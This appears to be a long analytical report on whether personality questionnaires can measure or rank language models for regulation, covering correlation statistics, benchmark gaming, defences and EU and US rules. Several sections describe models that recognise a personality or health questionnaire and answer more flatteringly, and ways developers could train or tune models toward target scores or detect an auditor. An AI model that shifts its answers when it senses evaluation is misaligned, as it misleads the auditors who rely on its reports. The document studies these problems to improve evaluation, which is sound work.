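Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions trigger a model's safety training. A statement that women are too easily offended is more obviously a test of bias than a request for a reference letter is. Larger models may be better at recognizing such tests without writing fairer letters. The desirable answer to a Big Five item such as "is talkative" is much less obvious, so the results might be milder for a personality inventory. But nearly every model can identify the desirable answer to "is sometimes rude to others".

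The tasks are rough measures. The researchers' list of stereotypically male words includes "do", and because they matched the beginnings of words, "document" would apparently count too. Such errors would normally weaken a correlation rather than turn it strongly negative. The small number of models is a bigger problem. Across 16 unrelated models, two rankings with no real connection would still have a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5 in 95% of cases. The sample also includes four Gemma models and five Qwen models, which probably resemble each other and so provide less evidence than nine unrelated models would.

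In the three areas the study tested, all of which matter to regulators, a good questionnaire score was not a reliable sign of good behaviour. But the study can't establish that good scores predict bad behaviour in models generally.

### Why the positive result is so different

Serapio-García and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between questionnaire scores and ratings of social media posts. Differences in what made the scores vary and in what counted as behaviour may explain why this result is so far from the correlations near zero.

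| Study | Prediction tested | Why scores differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serapio-García and colleagues | Within-model | Prompts set trait levels from very low to very high | 0.67 with ratings of posts |
| Han and colleagues | Within-model (headline figures) | Small changes in settings | Direction no better than chance |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, main tests | Within-model | Small changes in settings, or 30 characters | Big Five near zero |
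| Kocielnik and colleagues, extra test | Between-model | 11 different models | Large slopes in both directions |
| Jung and colleagues | Between-model | 16 different models | Weakly positive to strongly negative |

A correlation is easier to find when scores vary widely. Serapio-García and colleagues moved their characters across most of the scale, while switching from an empty system prompt to "You are a helpful assistant" hardly changes a model's scores. But spread isn't the whole explanation, because the 30 characters in the later study also produced varied and fairly stable self-descriptions, and the Big Five still didn't predict the models' choices.

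The behaviour being tested matters at least as much. The posts only had to express the same trait as the questionnaire answers. In the card game, the trait has to affect a different kind of output, a choice about risk, and that link is weak even in people. Kocielnik and colleagues accept that assigning a character reliably changes the style of a model's text, but they object to assuming that the model's choices will change too.

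The evidence does support a narrower claim. If a company prompts its chatbot to sound cheerful, an inventory may be a reasonable check on whether the prompt worked.

### The human benchmark

Even in people, traits predict particular behaviours only weakly. Kocielnik and colleagues, citing the psychologist Walter Mischel and later work, report that the correlation between a trait and a specific behaviour is rarely more than 0.20, compared with about 0.47 for intentions. It would be unfair to reject an inventory for use with models because it doesn't meet a standard that it also doesn't meet in people.

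But psychologists can use a weak correlation because they usually study hundreds of people and draw conclusions about averages. A regulator would be ranking perhaps ten models and naming each one. Suppose that scores and behaviour both follow a normal distribution. The chance that the higher-scoring of two models also shows more of the behaviour is then:

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Here r is the correlation across models. When r is 0.20, P is about 56%. Ten models make 45 pairs, and the table shows how many of these a ranking by score would order correctly on average.

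| Correlation | Where it comes from | Variation in behaviour explained | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No link | 0% | 22 or 23 |
| 0.20 | Upper end for traits in people | 4% | About 25 |
| 0.47 | Intentions in people | 22% | About 30 |
| 0.67 | Serapio-García and colleagues, within one model | 45% | 33 |

With a correlation of 0.20, ranking ten models by score would put about three more pairs in the right order than ranking them at random. The highest-scoring model would show the most of the behaviour about 16% of the time, compared with 10% for a model picked at random. A regulator couldn't responsibly use such a ranking to tell the public that one developer's model was riskier than another's.

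A correlation of this size can still be useful. Across several hundred model versions, the higher-scoring half would show more of the behaviour, by about a third of a standard deviation on average. That could interest a researcher who wants to know whether models in general are becoming more cautious. It might also help an auditor with a very small budget decide which models to test first, provided the auditor didn't skip a test because of a low score.

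The benchmark may also overestimate the correlation to expect in models. If a trait affected behaviour as it does in people, but the models' scores had only a quarter of the human spread, a correlation of 0.20 would shrink to about 0.05. This problem is likely among the well-known chatbots, whose agreeableness scores are nearly identical.

#### Predicting conduct in general

The best reply from defenders of inventories is that nobody regulates a card game. A regulator cares about conduct over thousands of situations, and traits predict averages over many behaviours better than they predict any one of them. If a trait correlates at r with each of k behaviours, and the behaviours correlate at c with one another, then its correlation with their average is:

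r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × c)

With ten behaviours, r at 0.20 and c at 0.10, this comes to 0.46. That would be a much more useful score.

The argument is sound for people, and nobody has ruled it out for models, but it works only if the trait relates to the separate behaviours in a consistent direction. In the between-model results above, neuroticism went with caution, as expected, but openness went with more bias instead of less. Links in opposite directions cancel out when averaged. The regulator would also need to measure many behaviours in many models to establish the correlation, and it would not need the questionnaire for models whose behaviour it had already measured.

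#### How many models a proper test would need

Ten models are far too few to determine whether a score predicts behavior. If a regulator tested ten and observed a correlation of 0.20, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.49 to 0.74, which is consistent with a strong positive correlation, no correlation or a fairly strong negative one. The regulator would need about 190 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20.

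Zierahn and colleagues tested more than 190 models, but models in the same family share much of their training. A test with 190 independent models may not be possible while so few companies build models from scratch. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 would require only about 30 models, and a much weaker correlation would be of little use for ranking developers.

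## How developers and models could game a known inventory

The studies so far tested models whose developers had little reason to care how the models scored on a personality inventory. That would change if a regulator published the scores. In the 1970s, two social scientists gave reasons to doubt claims like the fifth premise, which is that the scores would keep their meaning even then.

Writing in 1975 about attempts to steer the economy through the money supply, the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about social programmes, argued that the more people use a number to make decisions,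 the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

Under Goodhart's law, once developers aim for high conscientiousness scores on a personality inventory, those scores would stop correlating with careful behaviour, if they ever did. Under Campbell's law, pursuing the scores could also do harm in itself, for instance if a company spent months teaching its chatbot to describe itself as thorough instead of to check its work. Neither law specifies how much pressure causes these effects, so the details of each case matter.

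### Who would have to do what

A score can lose its meaning in at least four ways, and most of them don't require anyone to cheat.

| What happens | Who acts | Does anyone have to intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Items and scoring keys end up in training data | Whoever collects the training text | No |
| Training or standing instructions push the model towards a profile | The developer | No, though a developer could do it on purpose |
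| The developer publishes its most favourable version, run or protocol | The developer | Not always |
| The model detects a personality test and gives more flattering answers | The model | No |

A developer that trains its chatbot to be polite and calm will probably raise its agreeableness score and lower its neuroticism score, even if nobody at the company has looked at an inventory. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs of models before and after instruction tuning. It found that tuning made the models describe themselves more favourably without consistently changing the advice they were likely to give. Questionnaire scores for socially approved values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the researchers measured how likely each model was to express those values in answers to real users' questions, scores rose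 in seven comparisons and fell in five.

A developer can raise a model's score without any training by publishing only its best run, and this helps inconsistent models most. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had the same average agreeableness, 4.27, but GPT-4o's score varied more from run to run (a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.18). If the runs are normally distributed and the developer publishes only the best of ten, GPT-4o will score about 4.76 and GPT-5 about 4.55.

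Something similar has happened with another shared measure, Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4.

None of the studies in this section caught a developer training a model for a personality inventory. They show how easily it could happen.

### What the contamination study measured

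The contamination study by Han and colleagues provides the most systematic evidence on what models know about the inventories. They gave 21 models five tasks based on the BFI-44 and three other questionnaires, ran each task three times, and averaged the results.

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given the inventory's name and the item's number (similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
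| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 39% correct | 79% correct | None available |
| Match an item to its trait (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| State the score that each answer option earns (average error) | 0.44 points | 0.01 points | 1.60 points |
| Choose the answer that earns a requested score (average error) | 0.45 points | 0.10 points | 1.73 points |

The last three baselines are the scores random guessing would give on the BFI-44. F1 combines the share of a model's matches that are right with the share of the right matches it finds. Han and colleagues conclude that popular inventories are strongly contaminated and that models can adjust their answers to reach a target score.

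The results support the second conclusion better than the first. The baseline for the writing task is the similarity between an item and a plain definition of its trait. The average model did no better than this baseline, so it may have learned only roughly what a question about a trait such as extraversion would look like. GPT-5 clearly did better, especially on the BFI-44, where its similarity was 0.67.

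The keyword task gives stronger evidence that some models have memorized the items. On the BFI-44, GPT-5 recovered 84% of the missing words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 67%, and Qwen3 14B recovered 21%. But nobody has a capable model that certainly wasn't trained on the items, so it's unclear how many of the words a model could guess without having memorized them.

Song and colleagues found that models could tell what BFI-44 items measure, with an average F1 of 0.83. The models scored only 0.09 on realistic questions and answers that an earlier study had linked to traits and values through people's ratings. Matching the inventory items to traits may only require comprehension, since the prompt listed the possible traits and a model can connect "worries a lot" with neuroticism without a leaked scoring key. The inventory items also contain obvious cue words that the realistic ones mostly lack.

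The prompt also made the target-score task easier by giving the model the item, the name of the trait, the answer options and the score to reach (the lowest, middle or highest possible). The model only had to work out which way the item was keyed. Because the researchers asked for these scores, the result shows that the model can produce them, but not whether it would do so unasked.

A model doesn't seem to need to memorise the items to hit a requested score. Qwen3 14B wrote out items less accurately than the baseline, with a similarity of 0.20, and recovered 29% of the keywords across the four questionnaires, yet it landed within 0.15 points of the requested score on average. GPT-4o scored higher on both recall measures but missed by 0.77. This is a bigger problem for the fifth premise than contamination would be, because new items can fix contamination but can't stop a model from understanding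 them.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, was well known in people before anyone looked for it in chatbots. Salecha and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, published the best-known early evidence in 2024. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of between one and 20 items, starting a new conversation for every batch. These were GPT-4's average scores:

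| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Every trait moved in the flattering direction, by 1.2 human standard deviations on average. Going from one item to ten moved GPT-4 by 1.06 human standard deviations, Llama 3 by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62 and Llama 2 by only 0.18. These models are now old, but the pattern complicates comparisons between developers, because the same change of protocol improved some models' results much more than others'.

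Salecha and colleagues think the models inferred that they were being evaluated. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five random items more than 90% of the time. Paraphrasing the items barely changed the bias toward socially desirable answers, so recall of the exact wording can't be the whole cause. Reversing the wording of every item roughly halved the bias, which suggests that a tendency to agree explains at most part of it.

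A more mundane possibility is that GPT-4 gives cautious, middling answers when it sees a single odd statement, and more decided ones when it has some context. All five of its one-at-a-time scores are close to 3, the midpoint. But when the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey, its scores shifted even with one item per prompt, by about as much as they did with five, which counts against this explanation.

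O'Malley (2026) faced the same question with health questionnaires in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*. He asked four OpenAI models to answer as a random member of the public, 100 times with each item shown alone and 100 times with the whole form shown. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the models gave significantly healthier answers when shown the whole form. For example, GPT-4o mini's anxiety score fell from 15.80 to 7.65 out of 21.

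O'Malley points out that answers near the middle of the scale on isolated items could explain part of the change in anxiety and depression scores. They don't explain the alcohol results, because no model scored near the middle of that 40-point scale when the items were isolated. The two models in the GPT-4o family scored about 2.5 and 3, and the two reasoning models about 12 and 13. GPT-4o mini even reported more drinking when it saw the whole form. O'Malley claims to have shown only that the answers change when the items appear together, not that models infer they are being evaluated.

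#### The therapy study

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, tested newer models with a protocol called PsAIch, which treats the model as a psychotherapy client. A researcher playing the therapist asks about the model's early years, relationships and fears, then gives it a long series of clinical and personality questionnaires. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini accepted the client role and described their training as something like a difficult childhood, while Claude repeatedly declined the role.

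The researchers gave the models each questionnaire both one item per turn and all at once. On the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire with a maximum score of 21, the format completely changed some models' results.

| Model | One item at a time | Whole form |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, extended thinking | 12 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, standard thinking | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Expert | 7 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Beta | 7 | 7 |
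| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 15 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.0 Fast | 7 | 16 |

When shown the whole questionnaire, ChatGPT and Grok often named it and then mostly gave healthy answers. Gemini often named it too but kept reporting symptoms, in some cases worse ones, so recognising a test doesn't always lead to flattering answers. Testing with single items would have made ChatGPT with standard thinking and Gemini 3.0 Fast look equally anxious, but the whole questionnaire would have given them scores of 0 and 16 respectively.

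These are single scores without any measure of spread, and the setting had a large effect. In a separate experiment, warm and cognitive styles of therapy led to moderate or severe anxiety scores in 80% and 96% of sessions, respectively, while a neutral style led to such scores in no sessions. No regulator would test models this way, but the study shows that the same harmless-looking choice of format can move scores in opposite directions for models from different developers.

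#### Stakes that the prompt only implies

In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) examined whether models respond to implied incentives. They tested seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.3 and Mistral Large 3, on about 1,000 TRAIT scenarios for each of the three dark traits. In the baseline, they told the models that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In another condition, they told the models that the test was part of an application for a job at a psychological treatment centre, but not how to answer.

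Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism in the job application, and all seven scored lower on psychopathy, although several already scored near zero. A court setting had a smaller and less consistent effect. When the prompt described a leadership job that involved harming employees, most models scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism. When it explicitly told them to appear ruthless, most models' scores on those two traits rose by more than 70 percentage points.

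So replacing self-descriptions with scenarios doesn't solve the problem. It's less clear that the models were faking. A treatment centre calls for kindness, and a model that adapts its choices to the workplace in the prompt may be playing the role it was given. But when comparing developers, the size of the shift matters more than its cause. A developer whose standing instructions mention a caring profession might get lower dark-trait scores without any change to the underlying model.

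### Training a model towards a score

A developer could specify the personality profile it wants a model to show, instead of only hinting at it. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) describes a method that takes five target scores from 0 to 100 and makes a model express them. The method is intended to give chatbots adjustable personalities, and the paper does not suggest using it to fool an auditor.

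The method has two stages. In the first, a small network turns the five targets into 64 "soft prompt" vectors, which work like extra words placed before the user's text, except that training sets their values directly. The network learns from about 46,000 examples of dialogue and from questionnaires. For each questionnaire item, the researchers work out an answer consistent with the target profile and train the model to give it. This stage makes the conversation stilted, so the second stage trains a small add-on to make it sound natural again.

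Cho and colleagues used the Big Five Inventory and the 120-item IPIP-NEO in training, and two others, the BFI-2 and a ten-item form, for the final test. The measured scores followed the targets with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 and typical errors of 8.9 to 12.4 points out of 100, or about 0.36 to 0.50 on a five-point scale. A regulator who tried to catch this model by switching to a different Big Five inventory would therefore probably fail.

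A defender of the fifth premise can fairly argue that if a developer trains its model to be agreeable and the model becomes agreeable, the inventory has done some good, and there is no reason to catch such training. FATE-5 offers some support for this. In conversations between two chatbots with different trait targets, AI judges picked the one with more of the trait between 73% and 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human judges did so 79% of the time with one of the models.

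But these judges were rating manner in conversation. Earlier experiments found that telling models to adopt a trait changed how they described themselves far more than it changed their choices. A developer could also drop the dialogue half of the training and keep only the questionnaires. Nobody seems to have tested this, but there is little reason to expect it to improve a model's conduct.

The pressure to game an inventory would also depend on how the regulator used the scores. A Big Five inventory has no official pass mark, and high agreeableness may come with more sycophancy. If the regulator published profiles without stating a preference, developers would have a less obvious target, though they would still want to avoid the highest neuroticism score.

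### What employers learned about faking

Employers have given personality tests to job applicants for decades, so psychologists have a lot of evidence about how people answer when they want a good score. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999), in *Meta-Analyses of Fakability Estimates*, pooled experiments in which people took a test honestly and then again with instructions to look good. The smallest average improvement was 0.47 standard deviations, for agreeableness, and the largest was 0.93, for emotional stability.

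Real job applicants inflate their scores less. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Job Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) compared applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.11 higher on extraversion.

Psychologists agree that people can fake these tests but disagree about how much it matters. Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007), in *Personality Measurement, Faking, and Employment Selection*, studied 5,266 rejected job applicants who retook the same test six months later. The applicants had every reason to improve their answers, yet no more than 5.2% improved on any one scale, and scores were as likely to fall as to rise. Hogan and colleagues concluded that faking isn't a significant problem in real hiring. However, the applicants may have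 given their best possible answers both times.

Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996), in *Role of Social Desirability in Personality Testing for Personnel Selection*, called social desirability a red herring because correcting scores for it didn't improve predictions of job performance. Morgeson, Campion and colleagues (2007), in *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts*, agreed that such corrections don't help. They thought employers should expect faking and probably couldn't prevent it, but they were more worried that the tests predicted performance poorly.

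Part of this dispute comes from people looking at different statistics. Suppose a fifth of applicants inflate their scores by one standard deviation, regardless of how well they would do the job, and honest scores correlate with performance at 0.20. The faking lowers the correlation only to about 0.19, but if the employer hires the top 10% of scorers, the applicants who faked will get more than half of the jobs.

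A public ranking of models is much more like the hiring list than the correlation, because people will look at which model comes top. A job applicant sits the test once or twice, but a developer could practise on a public inventory as often as it liked and keep whichever version of its model scored best. At the prices assumed earlier, a thousand full runs would cost less than $2,000.

### The case of SWE-bench Verified

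AI developers have already had a similar experience with SWE-bench Verified, a shared benchmark of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. Each problem comes with tests that check whether a model's fix works. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after human reviewers filtered an earlier set, and developers widely quoted their scores on it when they launched new models.

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The company also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about one in six problems in the whole set, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch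 AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has since rated the benchmark as flawed.

The benchmark's problems were public and came from public code, so they ended up in training data, as one would expect. The case doesn't show that anyone cheated. The benchmark was also useful for a while, so a shared measure can be worth having even if it doesn't last.

A personality inventory would be more exposed to gaming from the start than a coding benchmark. The BFI-44 has been in circulation for more than 30 years, and its scoring key is on the open web. It would also be harder to tell when models' familiarity with the inventory had made their scores unreliable. An auditor has good reason to suspect memorisation if a model reproduces the original programmer's fix word for word, but not if it merely answers 4 to "is talkative".

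### Possible defences

#### New, hidden and disguised items

An auditor could deal with leaks, at least at first, by writing new items and keeping them secret. For an open model, the auditor can run the test on its own computers without sharing the items with anyone. For a model that only the developer hosts, every item passes through the developer's servers the first time the auditor uses it, so the inventory is secret only from people outside the auditor and the developers.

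The auditor could instead prepare parallel forms, which are different sets of items meant to give the same scores. If a model does much better on the public form than on a fresh one, it may have learned the public answers. But FATE-5's results on unfamiliar questionnaires suggest that this comparison catches only training narrowly on the public items. It also assumes that a model that wasn't trained to game the test would score the same on both forms, and someone would have to show this for each model.

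Disguising what the items measure might work better. Song and colleagues rewrote all 44 BFI items and the 40 items of a values questionnaire to remove obvious cue words. "Is talkative", for example, became a statement about keeping a conversation going long after other people have run out of things to say. Models became worse at identifying which trait an item measured, with F1 on the BFI falling from 0.85 to 0.68.

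The models' answers to the BFI items also became less consistent after the rewriting. On average, the trait that an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers before the rewriting and 24% afterwards, and the figure fell in all eight models. The researchers take this as evidence that much of the original consistency came from models recognising the trait, but the new items may also just be worse measures of it. In either case, an auditor who rewrote the items this way would make the test harder to game, but the trait scores would summarise a model's answers less well.

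#### Forced choice

Forced choice presents two statements that sound equally good, such as "pays attention to details" and "makes people feel at ease," and the model has to choose which fits it better. If it rated them separately, it could give both a 5.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built such a test from IPIP items. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of each statement on a nine-point scale, then formed 30 pairs of statements from different traits with ratings no more than 0.18 points apart. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered in both the paired format and an ordinary rating format as 50 invented characters, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make a really good impression.

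With ordinary ratings, the instruction to look good shifted scores significantly in the flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With the pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. The study used fairly recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.5. However, the pairs recovered the characters' intended personalities less well than the ratings did, although most correlations with the intended scores stayed above 0.50. This may be partly because the pairs gave only 30 answers per character instead of 60.

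Scoring is a bigger obstacle for a regulator. If the tester counts which statements a model prefers, 30 pairs always produce 30 points to divide among five traits. A model that is high on every desirable trait could get the same result as one that is low on all of them. Okada and colleagues avoided this by fitting a statistical model to the 50 characters' answers and estimating trait levels from the pattern of choices. Their study doesn't cover a regulator that tests each model as itself and so has only one respondent per model.

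Pairing statements that sound equally good removes only the general pull towards the better-sounding answer. If developers knew that a regulator cared most about agreeableness, they could train a model to prefer the agreeable statement in every pair where one appeared.

#### Built-in validity scales

Some inventories include extra scales to detect unreliable answers. The best-known example is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical test of 567 true-or-false statements. *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues, 2025) adapted the MMPI for language models, and its checks caught some unreliable answers. The researchers excluded Falcon 7B Instruct because it answered "true" 96% of the time. Another check detects contradictory answers to related statements, and the results of models that exceeded the usual human limit were untrustworthy.

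These checks find careless respondents. A capable model that answers to look good, whether or not a developer trained it to, would have no reason to contradict itself. When Vasiliuk and colleagues gave large instruction-tuned models descriptions of characters with strong traits, the scores moved in the intended direction 98% to 100% of the time.

The MMPI also has scales meant to detect people who present themselves too favourably, but these are hard to interpret for a chatbot. Vasiliuk and colleagues found that models' scores on the Defensiveness scale correlated strongly with their results on safety and reasoning benchmarks and with the length of their replies, so the scale seems to measure more than faking. Similar scales for people rely on claims that are too good to be true, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases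 in LLMs*, 2024). A person who agrees with that is probably exaggerating, but a chatbot that apologises whenever a user objects may be describing itself quite accurately.

#### Testing by outsiders

If an auditor runs the test, the developer can't publish the best of ten runs or choose the format that suits its model. This is the simplest defence, since it needs no new items or statistics, and probably the most useful. The auditor has to fix the protocol before seeing any scores, or it could make the same choices itself.

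Outside testing doesn't stop a developer from training a model to give better answers to the inventory. The developer could also, in principle, detect the auditor's account or a familiar sequence of BFI items and add a standing instruction that improves the answers. Auditors could make this detection harder by using ordinary customer accounts and mixing the items with other requests.

They could also measure how easily a score moves. Okada and colleagues recommend publishing, next to the profile, how much scores shift between instructions to answer honestly and instructions to look good. A model whose agreeableness rises from 3.6 to 4.8 when asked to make a good impression deserves less trust than one that stays near 4.0, though a developer could train for stability too.

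### Secret items or public checking

Keeping the items secret would remove much of the appeal of a shared inventory, because outsiders could not rerun the test, rescore the answers under a different rule or point out badly worded questions. They would have to trust the auditor's scores. So would a developer that disputed its result, unless the auditor gave up the secrecy by showing it the items.

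As a compromise, an auditor can keep the items secret until testing ends and then publish them. Before the test, the auditor can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the items, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single word. Once the items are public, anyone can check that they match the code and rerun the test on models that are still available. But the auditor then needs new items for the next round, and a way to tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or from the new items.

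Keeping the questions secret may be worth the loss of outside scrutiny for a coding test, because a model has to solve a problem it has never seen. Secrecy does less for a personality inventory, since a model can identify the better-looking answer to "I keep my promises" even if the statement is new to it. It would protect an inventory mainly against memorised answers, while making it harder for outsiders to notice a selective protocol or a scoring mistake.

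## How a weak score can gain authority in regulation

A weak score can do the most harm once a rule depends on it. Current rules for advanced AI models mostly concern catastrophic risks, and none of the duties described below requires a personality inventory. But some would allow one, so a regulator could use a score from a research paper in making a decision.

### What the rules ask for now

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The only method the clause names is adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

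The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more detailed than the Act, and companies can sign it as one way of showing that they comply. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues chaired the groups behind its safety chapter. Signatories evaluate a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. The Code lists ten propensities, including a tendency to make things up, discriminatory bias, disregard for the law, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems.

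None of the ten is a Big Five trait. The Code's example methods don't mention personality inventories, but they do include "Q&A sets", and an inventory is a set of questions and answers.

Three American states have laws on the largest developers of advanced models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives a new state office the power to make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

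Illinois's SB 315 broadly follows the New York law and California's SB 53, but adds a yearly independent audit from January 1, 2028. Neither of the other two states requires one (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Law firms' accounts of all three laws describe duties about catastrophic risk and serious incidents but don't mention trait scores.

A developer can still put a trait score in a system card, the document it publishes alongside a new model, even if no rule requires it. Some developers may therefore report inventory scores even though these rules don't mention inventories.

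### Whether an inventory would meet the Code's standard

The Code of Practice requires evaluations in a full risk assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An inventory would do well on one of these and badly on another.

| Requirement | What it means in the Code | How an inventory would do |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions | Achievable for one unchanged model under a fixed protocol |
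| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible within the test, for example because developers kept the test data out of training and testers varied the prompts | Mixed: varying the prompts is cheap, but the items and scoring keys are public |
| External validity | The result can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | Poor: links between scores and behaviour are weak or run in both directions |

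A provider would have trouble defending a Big Five profile as its main evidence on propensities. The Code also requires testers to reduce the risk that a model deceives them and to match the setting in which people will use the model. Rating itself from 1 to 5 on an inventory is a very different task from, for example, handling a company's email as an assistant.

But these requirements apply only to full assessments. Between them, providers run "lighter-touch" evaluations at set points in a model's life and use the results to help decide whether to look more closely. A questionnaire that costs about $2 and nearly always returns the same pleasant profile would suit a provider that wanted to avoid a closer look.

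There is another possible way in, through an exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. To claim it, a provider must show that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the risk in question;
- the new model scores no higher than the old one on light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
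- it knows of no difference between the models, including in their propensities, that would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk. The benchmarks in the second condition presumably measure dangerous capabilities, since a higher score counts against the model. There is no agreed view on whether a higher trait score is better or worse. A provider could find a trait score more useful under the third condition, as evidence that a model's propensities haven't changed.

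That would be poor evidence, because scores on these inventories hardly differ between well-known models. An auditor using the BFI would have found almost no change in agreeableness over three generations of OpenAI models. The Code asks providers to allow a wide safety margin for measurement error, which helps with noise but doesn't correct for a test that is insensitive to the differences that matter.

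### How a number gains force

A score could gain authority in five steps. The evidence for the first two is fairly good. The last three are conjecture for personality inventories, although other tests have gone through similar steps or could do so under the rules.

| Step | Closest documented case | Status for inventories |
|---|---|---|
| A human label suggests more than the test measured | Researchers began to describe benchmarks as measures of intelligence | Likely |
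| Caveats drop out as others retell the result | Cambridge's publicity for the Serapio-García study | Documented in part |
| An official body adopts the score | Developers put human exam results in their technical reports | Conjecture |
| Someone sets a threshold | The Code requires measurable risk tiers | Conjecture |
| Better but costlier tests lose out | The Code's exemption for similarly safe models | Conjecture |

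#### The label

Sühr and colleagues' position paper traces how researchers' descriptions of benchmarks changed. The creators of MNIST and ImageNet, two early image collections, called them datasets or databases. In 2020, the paper introducing the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU described it as measuring knowledge that a model had acquired in training. The paper introducing its successor, MMLU-Pro, then described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", which the creators of those three benchmarks had not claimed.

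Personality inventory scores come with human labels from the start, so they can gain authority without this history. Someone who reads that a model scored 4.7 on conscientiousness can conclude that it is careful without reading an enthusiastic summary. Readers could also connect the label to a legal category. The Code lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity, and a conscientiousness score sounds like evidence about it.

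The label is also very hard to refute. Sühr and colleagues describe a typical study that finds no significant difference between a model's average Big Five scores and people's, and concludes that the model has a human-like personality. In one large sample, people's averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale. A model that answered 3 to everything would score 3.0 on every trait and look moderately human. If its scores had been far from the human averages, the researchers could still have said that it had a personality, just a different one.

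They compare this to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor might give a reading, but nobody would take a reading of 0 to mean that the robot had died.

#### From the paper to the press release

The publicity for the study by Serapio-García and colleagues shows what can happen to caveats. St John's College, Cambridge, opens its article by announcing the "first scientifically validated" personality test for chatbots. Cambridge Judge Business School uses almost the same words and adds that chatbots' personality can be "reliably tested".

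In the preprint, Serapio-García and colleagues make a narrower claim, that measurements are reliable and valid for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". They also list several limits:

- They tested the models only in English, and most of the models' training text came from Western European and North American users.
- People normally use these models to write text, not to rank answer options, so written answers might give a more realistic estimate of their behaviour.
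- The behavioural task, writing social media posts, took a single turn each time and gives only a partial picture of validity outside the questionnaire.
- Other questionnaires might work better or worse.
- Validation is "ongoing".

The St John's article mentions none of these limits. It presents validity as a property of the test, whereas in the preprint validity depends on the model, the prompt and the language.

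The press office isn't solely responsible, because the preprint itself calls the method a "construct validated auditing tool", and its heading for the social media experiment refers to "real-world tasks". The St John's article repeats that phrase. It also keeps the important caveat that smaller and base models gave inconsistent answers, and it quotes Gregory Serapio-García at length on the danger of trusting questionnaires. He adds that if people don't know what they are measuring or enforcing, "there's no point in setting up rules in the first place". Someone who read only the article's first sentence would miss these reasons for doubt.

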